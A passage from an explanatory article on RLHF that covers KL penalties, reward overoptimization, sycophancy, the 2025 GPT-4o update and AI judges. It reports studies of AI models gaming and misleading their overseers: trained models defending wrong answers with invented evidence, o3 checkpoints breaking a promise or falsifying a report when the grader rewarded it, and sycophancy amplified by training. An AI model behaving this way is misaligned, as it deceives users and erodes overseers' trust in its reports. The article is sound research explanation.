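In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can make the penalty negligible by changing its answers less often, but to ones with more extreme rewards. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, users gain nothing, because nearly every answer is the same as before and the rest are overrated. A small KL divergence would not reveal the problem. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

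The penalty can work very well when the reward model's error is light-tailed. If the error is also independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without bound as β falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent. If annotators reward confidence, for example, the error may be largest for confidently wrong answers.

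They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling and one from OpenAssistant. On 16,000 texts from a Llama 2 chat model, Starling's scores were roughly normal, and so were the OpenAssistant model's scores on random strings of tokens. An outlier made Starling's scores on random strings ambiguous. They also used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling scored highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

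These results suggest that neither model has heavy-tailed errors, but 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about answers that occur once in a million, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors. Even heavy-tailed errors wouldn't make failure certain. The theorem shows that bad policies exist but not that training will find them, and a limit on the reward would rule them out. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

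### How developers use the penalty now

Recent research on the KL term mostly concerns mathematics and other tasks where a program checks the answers. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek uses. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and GRPO rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

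Vojnovic and Yun show that this changes how the policy combines the reward with the reference model. If the policy writes only the brief and cautious headache answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the gap between their scores irrelevant. With large groups and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy gives the brief answer about 85% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.04, a default in one popular software library. These percentages are the same whether the gap is 0.85, as with a seven-to-three vote, or 5, as with a nearly unanimous one.

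The penalty may also differ from the one the developer intended. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from the answers the policy writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimates. For each token, K1 is ln(π/π_ref), and K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. Both give the right divergence on average. But the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model during training, depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

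| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct penalty, stable training | No penalty on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong penalty, training collapsed | A different penalty, but stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no pull towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which in effect measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths problems with β = 0.05. The model scored 6% higher on similar problems and 19% higher on science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss.

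Results on whether to keep the penalty are mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small Qwen model averaged 53.4% on maths tests with the penalty and 54.0% without it. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04 delayed training collapse but lowered accuracy. *Translation with Thought* (2026) got its best machine translation results with β between 0.001 and 0.005, and its outputs were shorter and less informative without the penalty. When *Ring-Zero* (2026) removed the penalty from a trillion-parameter model, training failed completely. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that staying close to a capable starting model preserves useful variety, while staying close to a weak one holds back learning, which could partly explain the mixed results.

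*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's description of one of its models, reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. This makes sense if the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward, because a program that checks answers makes fewer errors than a reward model does. The finding isn't evidence that developers can safely drop the penalty when the reward comes from human preferences. DeepSeek trained this model on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage, and corrected the bias in the K3 estimate. It also left out the division by the standard deviation, so the size of a reward gap again affects the size of the update.

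Some methods penalise distance from the recent copy of the policy that wrote the current batch of answers, rather than from the original reference model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without this penalty on tasks where rewards were rare. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also penalises distance from the policy that wrote the answers. By adjusting the penalty's strength for each token, it did better than a plain KL penalty in all six of its experiments. Such penalties steady the training, but the copy changes as the policy does, so over many steps they don't keep the policy near the original reference model.

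*ARMOR* (2026) keeps the original model as its standard but finds that the usual penalty preserves only part of what that model could do. The penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it strongly discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give but does much less to keep the policy giving answers that the reference model often gave. Raising β barely helped, and the paper proposes adding anchor answers from outside the current policy to the training data. In the headache example, a policy that has stopped giving the cautious answer gives the reward model no examples of it to score, so the policy has little chance of learning to give that answer again.

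## What happens when the learned reward is pursued hard?

The longer training runs, and the weaker the penalty, the more often the policy gives the answers that the reward model scores highest. Those scores tend to be too high. Suppose ten answers to the headache question are equally good, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors average zero across all ten, but the top-scoring answer is the one with the largest positive error, and its score is about 0.8 too high on average. With 1,000 equally good answers, the top score is about 1.6 too high. Underrated answers don't balance this out, because training makes the policy give them less often.

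Random errors waste some of the effort without making the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true value X and error Z are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. An answer with score s then has an expected true value of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the learned reward scores each answer as its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. An answer's expected true value is then 0.8 times its score, so an answer that scores 1 has an expected true value of 0.8, and one that scores 5 has an expected true value of 4. The expected shortfall grows from 0.2 to 1, but the higher-scoring answer is still better on average.

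Quality falls when the policy reaches answers unlike any that annotators compared. Suppose the headache answers in the dataset had zero to three warnings, and those with more warnings usually won. The reward model may learn to add 0.4 points for each warning. No label shows where the bonus should stop, so an answer with 30 warnings earns 12 extra points, although nobody would want to read it. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while quality by the intended standard falls. Gao and colleagues use terms from an earlier classification of Goodhart's law, calling the harmless shrinkage regressional and the failure on unfamiliar answers extremal.

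### Finding the turning point

Researchers would need fresh human judgments at many points in training to locate that stage with people. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a model in place of human annotators. They chose the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" judge and defined its scores as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised a policy against them, and checked the results with the gold judge.

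The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a sets the early gains, and b sets how strongly errors pull the score back. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the whole curve follows from the two coefficients. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it looks like this:

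| Answers drawn | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b). In this example, ten draws give 83% of the possible gain, and 60,000 draws give less than ten do. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it at 60,000 and found that it still held.

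Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. More labels helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped a lot, but training four times on the same labels didn't help. A policy five times larger gained less from training because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

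Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so no single KL value is a safe limit for every method. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

An experiment with a synthetic judge leaves out the errors people make when they tire, skim or are fooled by an answer, because whatever the judge prefers counts as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people intend. They also note that two reward models may resemble each other in ways that a reward model and a person don't. Still, the rise and fall also occurs with human judges. In *Learning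 to summarize from human feedback*, light optimization produced summaries that annotators liked better, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the annotators' choices.

### What later experiments changed

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The formula fit the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

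Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the turning point depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M random answers is at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Once K passes roughly ln M, the labels can't support any further gain, and more optimization only risks exploiting errors.

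Under this rule, more data raises the ceiling only slowly, because logarithms grow slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises ln M from 11.5 to 13.8, and the ceiling by only about 10%. The theory assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to every other's, whereas a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. The rule still accounted for 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The judge in those experiments was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

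### How a slight taste for agreement grows

In the experiments above, the judge is correct and the errors come from the reward model's imperfect copy of it. Sycophancy, the habit of affirming a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, can instead begin with the judges. If annotators slightly prefer agreeable answers, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will reward agreement, and training will then amplify that preference.

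Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. They start from the exact solution for the penalised policy, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. The share of endorsing answers then changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

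where both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's answers. The share rises if endorsing answers have a higher exp(r/β) on average than the others, and falls if they have a lower one. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the KL coefficient.)

Suppose someone writes, "My headaches come from the full moon, don't they?" The reference model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the mistake. Annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time, so the learned reward for agreeing is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

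| KL coefficient β | How often the trained policy agrees |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

A preference that would barely show up in a survey becomes the policy's normal behaviour at a common setting of β. The same arithmetic sharpened the seven-to-three vote on the headache answers, but here it makes a false answer more likely. A reference model that rarely agrees with the false claim offers some protection. If it agrees only once in 10,000 answers, the policy at β = 0.1 still agrees less than once in 1,000.

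Strong optimization can also produce sycophancy even when agreeing answers score worse on average, because exp(r/β) heavily weights the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score +1. With the same reference model, the policy at β = 1 agrees 11% of the time, about half as often as before training, so a developer who tested only this lightly trained policy would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. At β = 0.1, the policy agrees 99.6% of the time, nearly always in the charming way.

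Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

The paper measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. Each prompt combined a factual question with a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the theory predicts, increasing n in best-of-n selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning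 than before it.

On most of these prompts, the reward favoured the truth, and pursuing the reward harder helped. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it connects reward to behaviour but doesn't show that the reward came from annotators' taste. Answers written under instruction to agree with a mistake may also differ from answers that agree with one spontaneously.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep the rate of agreement at the reference model's level. In the full-moon example, the penalty would be 0.20, which exactly cancels the annotators' preference. Training would need a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could exploit the detector's errors as well as the reward's.

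### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

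OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, covering correctness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

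OpenAI has not published how it weighted the reward signals, but invented numbers can show how adding a useful signal might tip training toward agreement. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeing answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.1 higher, and training favors agreement. The switch happens at one-third, which can't be seen by examining either signal alone.

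A user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, usually moments after reading it. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most agreement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, attributes the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. But none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Automated evaluations looked good, though none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tested the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on their reactions, and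 later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal: thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to please users as they read its answers will do well on a test that measures their immediate reactions. The testers applied the written standard instead, and OpenAI overrode their judgment.

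Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also human judgments, and more direct ones than a contractor's, so someone might object that OpenAI overrode its users when it withdrew a model they had liked. OpenAI says it is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly, which in Coyne's terms treats the ratings as evidence rather than votes. The company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. The explanation of the cause comes only from OpenAI, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

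### When annotators can't see the mistake

People may prefer an agreeable answer even when they know a franker one would be more accurate. The problem is harder when they want the accurate answer but can't identify it. Wen and colleagues studied this second case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct.

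After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct any more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model got better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented or selective evidence. Some of its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

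Training produced persuasive errors even though nobody had asked for them. If evaluators approve some wrong answers and reject others, training reinforces whatever the approved ones have in common. The evaluators worked under a tight time limit, so more time or better tools would presumably have reduced the effect, but most annotators also work under tight time limits.

### Learning what the grader wants

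A policy can score well by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader (whatever process scores its answers) will reward. Both strategies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two strategies by changing what models believed about the grader.

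The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictitious documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses that style more than the second does, the model's behaviour depends more on its beliefs about the grader than on its beliefs about users. The researchers also compared the grader's influence with that of OpenAI's leadership and of invented EU laws.

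The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to the documents. Of the four evaluations they examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two showed mixed results.

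A second experiment concerned honesty rather than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

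Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the higher rate. It did so about as often after learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but almost never after learning that the grader wanted it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same widening gap.

These results don't carry over directly to human feedback. The grader in the documents was an automated judge of code, and o3's run focused on capabilities rather than annotators' preferences. The effect may also depend on the model. A course project tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). But if a policy did treat a reward model fitted to annotators' labels this way, it would follow their judgment only while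 it expected to be scored on it.

Researchers have begun to model mathematically why training would encourage such a tendency. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. In its toy model, the reward depended only on an answer's quality. A second trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good answers, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no answer showed the trait, its frequency did not change. Shapira and colleagues derived the same covariance rule for sycophancy.

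Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms. Højmark and colleagues suggest that one such pressure arises because anticipating the grader helps in almost every task, while a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it is very rare at the start.

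### What new labels can correct

Pursuing a learned reward can still improve a model. Every gold curve in the 2022 experiment rises before it falls, and developers can stop near the top. The annotators who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 judged the finished policy's answers directly, so errors in the reward model couldn't have inflated their verdict.

Developers can also keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. The headache answer with 30 warnings scores well only because no annotator has seen one like it. Once the policy starts writing such answers, annotators can compare them with shorter ones and reject them, and the next reward model will learn where the bonus should stop. Anthropic's researchers did this for their early assistant, retraining the reward model and the policy on new comparisons about once a week. In a test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the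 policy whose data included comparisons of answers from the retrained policies.

Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula for reinforcement learning that the gold score rises by b × d × ln k if the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. At the distance where a single reward model would reach its peak, the gold score is b × d, so two stages would raise it by 69% and four would more than double it. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in each stage and that the distances add up. It fails for very many stages, because each stage is then short and the formula breaks down over short distances. Collecting new labels also leaves a unchanged, so the part of the shortfall that comes from random error remains.

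The correction works only if annotators recognise the error. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have approved many of the wrong answers again. If annotators still choose agreement 55% of the time in the full-moon example, a second round of labels gives agreement the same reward lead of 0.20. If the developer starts that round from the policy that already agrees 65% of the time, with β at 0.1, the resulting policy will agree 93% of the time.

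## How much human judgment remains when AI models give the feedback?

Fresh labels cost money every time the policy changes, and people can't always spot the mistakes those labels should correct. Developers therefore get some of their feedback from AI judges that compare answers using written principles, AI models that score each answer point by point against a rubric, and programs that check whether an answer is correct. People still make decisions in all three methods, but mostly about rules and tests rather than individual answers.

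| Source of feedback | What people still decide | What no longer reaches the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with written principles | The principles, the prompts, which model acts as judge, and whether its choices are good enough | How people would split on a particular pair, and objections that no principle covers |
| Rubric | The criteria and how many points each one earns | Any quality missing from the list |
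| Automatic check | The problems, and the correct answers or tests | Whether a correct answer is clear, tactful or useful |

### Written principles

Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this method, constitutional AI, in 2022. An AI model compared pairs of answers using principles from a written list, and Anthropic used the model's choices to train the reward model on harmlessness. People still made the choices about helpfulness.

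For the headache question, the principle might be "choose the answer a careful pharmacist would prefer". The developer writes this once, and the judge applies it to every medical question. The judge would probably pick the cautious answer, so the developer's one sentence would outweigh seven of the ten annotators. Asking the judge ten times wouldn't reproduce the seven-to-three split, because with the randomness in its output switched off, it would normally give the same verdict each time.

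A judge may also apply the same principle more or less strictly depending on the text around it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked whether a 10-year-old could safely take melatonin to sleep. The AI's answer called it generally safe, suggested trying it for a few weeks and didn't recommend seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the rule.

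Nearly all the inconsistencies went in this direction, so a developer who tests a judge one rule at a time will overestimate how strict it is in use. Every model that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew. Retraining a judge and writing clearer rules helped, but prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgment into parts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using rubric scores to train models on tasks that no program can check. A rubric for the headache question might give 3 points for naming a suitable painkiller, 2 for the right dose, 2 for listing symptoms that need a doctor, and 1 for staying under 100 words. The cautious answer then scores 7 and the brief one 6. If the list of symptoms were worth only half a point, the cautious answer would score 5.5 and rank below the brief one.

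A rubric that assigns points to safety and brevity makes the trade-off between them visible, which a preference label doesn't. But whoever sets the points decides the trade-off for everyone, and the rubric doesn't record who would have set them differently.

UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, contains AI-generated scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a version popular for DPO training reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, so when helpfulness conflicts with safety, the label has to favour one of them. Safety isn't among the four scored qualities, so a warning about painkillers affects the scores only if the AI judge considers it part of being helpful or truthful.

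### The UltraFeedback scoring error

Some of UltraFeedback's labels were the opposite of what the AI judge had concluded. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the dataset by overall score and browsed the answers at the top. The answers were often worse than their scores suggested, and the judge's written critiques of them were highly negative.

In a November 2023 GitHub post, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, dvsrepo (2023) reports that answers given the lowest scores, 1 or less, ended up with high ones, such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Those numbers would fit a processing step that multiplied small scores by ten. dvsrepo had by then reviewed a few hundred top-scoring answers by hand.

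Argilla trained Notus on labels based on the average score across the separate criteria instead of the overall score. Notus beat Zephyr, a model trained the same way on the original scores, on two benchmarks and roughly matched it on a third. Wu writes, without citing a source, that corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Some of those changes may come from the switch to averages rather than from correcting the error.

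This was the same kind of accident as the flipped sign in Ziegler and colleagues' work, where the judgments were sound but the code reversed them. Anyone who read the top answers could have noticed the error, but fewer people have a reason to read the answers when a dataset needs no annotators.

### Automatic checks

A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run code against tests. For such tasks, these checks usually provide better evidence than an annotator's opinion, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted wrong programs. People still choose the problems and write the tests, and programs with faults that the tests miss will be rewarded.

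Most of what annotators judge has no such test. For the headache question, a program could check that the dose is below the recommended maximum. If both answers pass, they earn the same reward, so which one the trained model favors depends on the reference model's tendencies, and the annotators' views about warnings and brevity have no influence.

Automatic checks can also cover behaviour if somebody has built a benchmark for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems in a small model, including deception and sycophancy, and measured success with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. The improvements held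 on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in longer conversations.

Chen and colleagues argue that the task is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. But the people who wrote the benchmark had already decided what counts as deception. Arguing for more of these tests in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly says that researchers must still decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some problems are hard to turn into a number.

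### Do AI judges choose as people would?

Bavaresco (2025) found that AI judges were reliable on some tasks, but that results varied greatly with the property being judged and the expertise of the people they were compared with. A developer therefore has to check an AI judge against human judges on the specific task it will be used for.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines a task on which even experts disagree, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about what guessing would give. Agreement reached 68% only for revised scores in which a researcher was strongly confident.

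Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs where one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. On these 92 pairs, the best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The human figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the comparison combined scores from different people. Where one other researcher had scored both, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

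With so few pairs, Fable 5's 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which puts it narrowly above chance. No other model was clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

Part of Fable 5's result came from written human guidance, since it scored only 46% without the researchers' rubric. With the rubric, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. The models appeared to reward proposals for answering the question closely, although the rubric told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

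A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the AI judges had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the AI judges wrote little and couldn't search the web. In transcripts of the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, and only 17% from misreading. The selection of pairs removed most of the disagreement, so a perfect score would show only that a judge agrees with confident individuals about clear cases, not that it reproduces the researchers' range of views.

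Baig and colleagues mention other research that measures judgment against experimental results instead of experts' preferences. A model could be poor at predicting what researchers prefer but good at predicting what will work. Predicting what will work is more useful to a developer who wants evidence about facts, but it can't replace predicting preferences when the developer wants to know what people think.

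### The right choice for another reason

An AI judge can also pick the same answer as a person for a different reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution equally accurate and chose the first for its structure. The human critic had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. If a judge learns from such cases to favor the better-structured answer, it will choose badly when that answer is wrong.

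When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on HelpSteer3 pairs, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. This rarely happened in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by luck. But a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. If it had a sound reason for 60% of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would choose correctly on 80%, and a quarter of those correct choices would be guesses.

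Wang and colleagues called a critique flawed when it overlapped too little with the main points of a human critique, so some critiques they called flawed may have given good reasons that the person hadn't mentioned. Still, the human critiques helped models judge other critiques. On 49 hand-checked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound in 73% of cases when asked directly, and in 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%.

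### Judges under pressure

Wu adapted the swapped-answer experiment to AI judges. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

The models could check their first reply, which was still in the conversation, while the human participants saw only the swapped answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were better than the people at identifying their own preferences. When Wu had the models reply with just a letter and no explanation, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim.

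In a separate condition, Wu correctly told the model judges which answer they had chosen, then said the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many HH-RLHF pairs are close in quality. Wu's human participants matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu didn't pressure people the same way, so the experiment can't show that they would have kept their choices.

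The result matters more for checking a judge than for ordinary labelling, where nobody argues with it. If a researcher questions a verdict and the judge changes it, the researcher has learned very little about which answer is better. An answer that contains an argument for its own quality might also exert some of this pressure, but Wu didn't test that.

### How laboratories divide the work

Lambert notes that no public information shows how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people. OpenAI's account of the reward signals in the 2025 GPT-4o update doesn't give the human share either. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, writes that earlier OpenAI models supervised GPT-6 Astra's training. That could mean they graded its answers, or only that they monitored the training run for problems.

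Research papers are more specific, although they describe experiments rather than finished products. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give an AI judge no reward for a wrong choice, a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and a bonus if its critique also matches a person's. People write critiques for only some of the pairs. A second model learns from those pairs to predict the reward for the rest, and the researchers keep updating it as the judge changes. The results were comparable to those from using human critiques for every pair. People still provide reasons, but for most pairs the reward depends on a model's prediction instead of a human critique.

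### What AI feedback offers

Cost is the simplest argument for AI judges. Wang and colleagues list a price of $2 per million tokens for GPT-5 mini, so 100,000 judgments of 1,000 tokens each would cost $200. A developer could afford to relabel a whole dataset whenever the principles change, which would be impractical with contractors.

AI judges don't get tired and can apply one standard to every pair, whereas people in the small repeat test described earlier changed about a third of their choices after three days. But an AI judge's consistency can be superficial. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect of order, but the models that shifted most still tended to score worse.

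Written principles let outsiders see and dispute what a developer is asking for. If the developer also publishes the judge, outsiders can rerun its decisions, which nobody can do with a contractor who has left the project. Publishing only the principles reveals less. A reader of the Model Spec can find the rule on regulated advice, but can't tell from it that a judge might accept the melatonin answer.

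### What it loses

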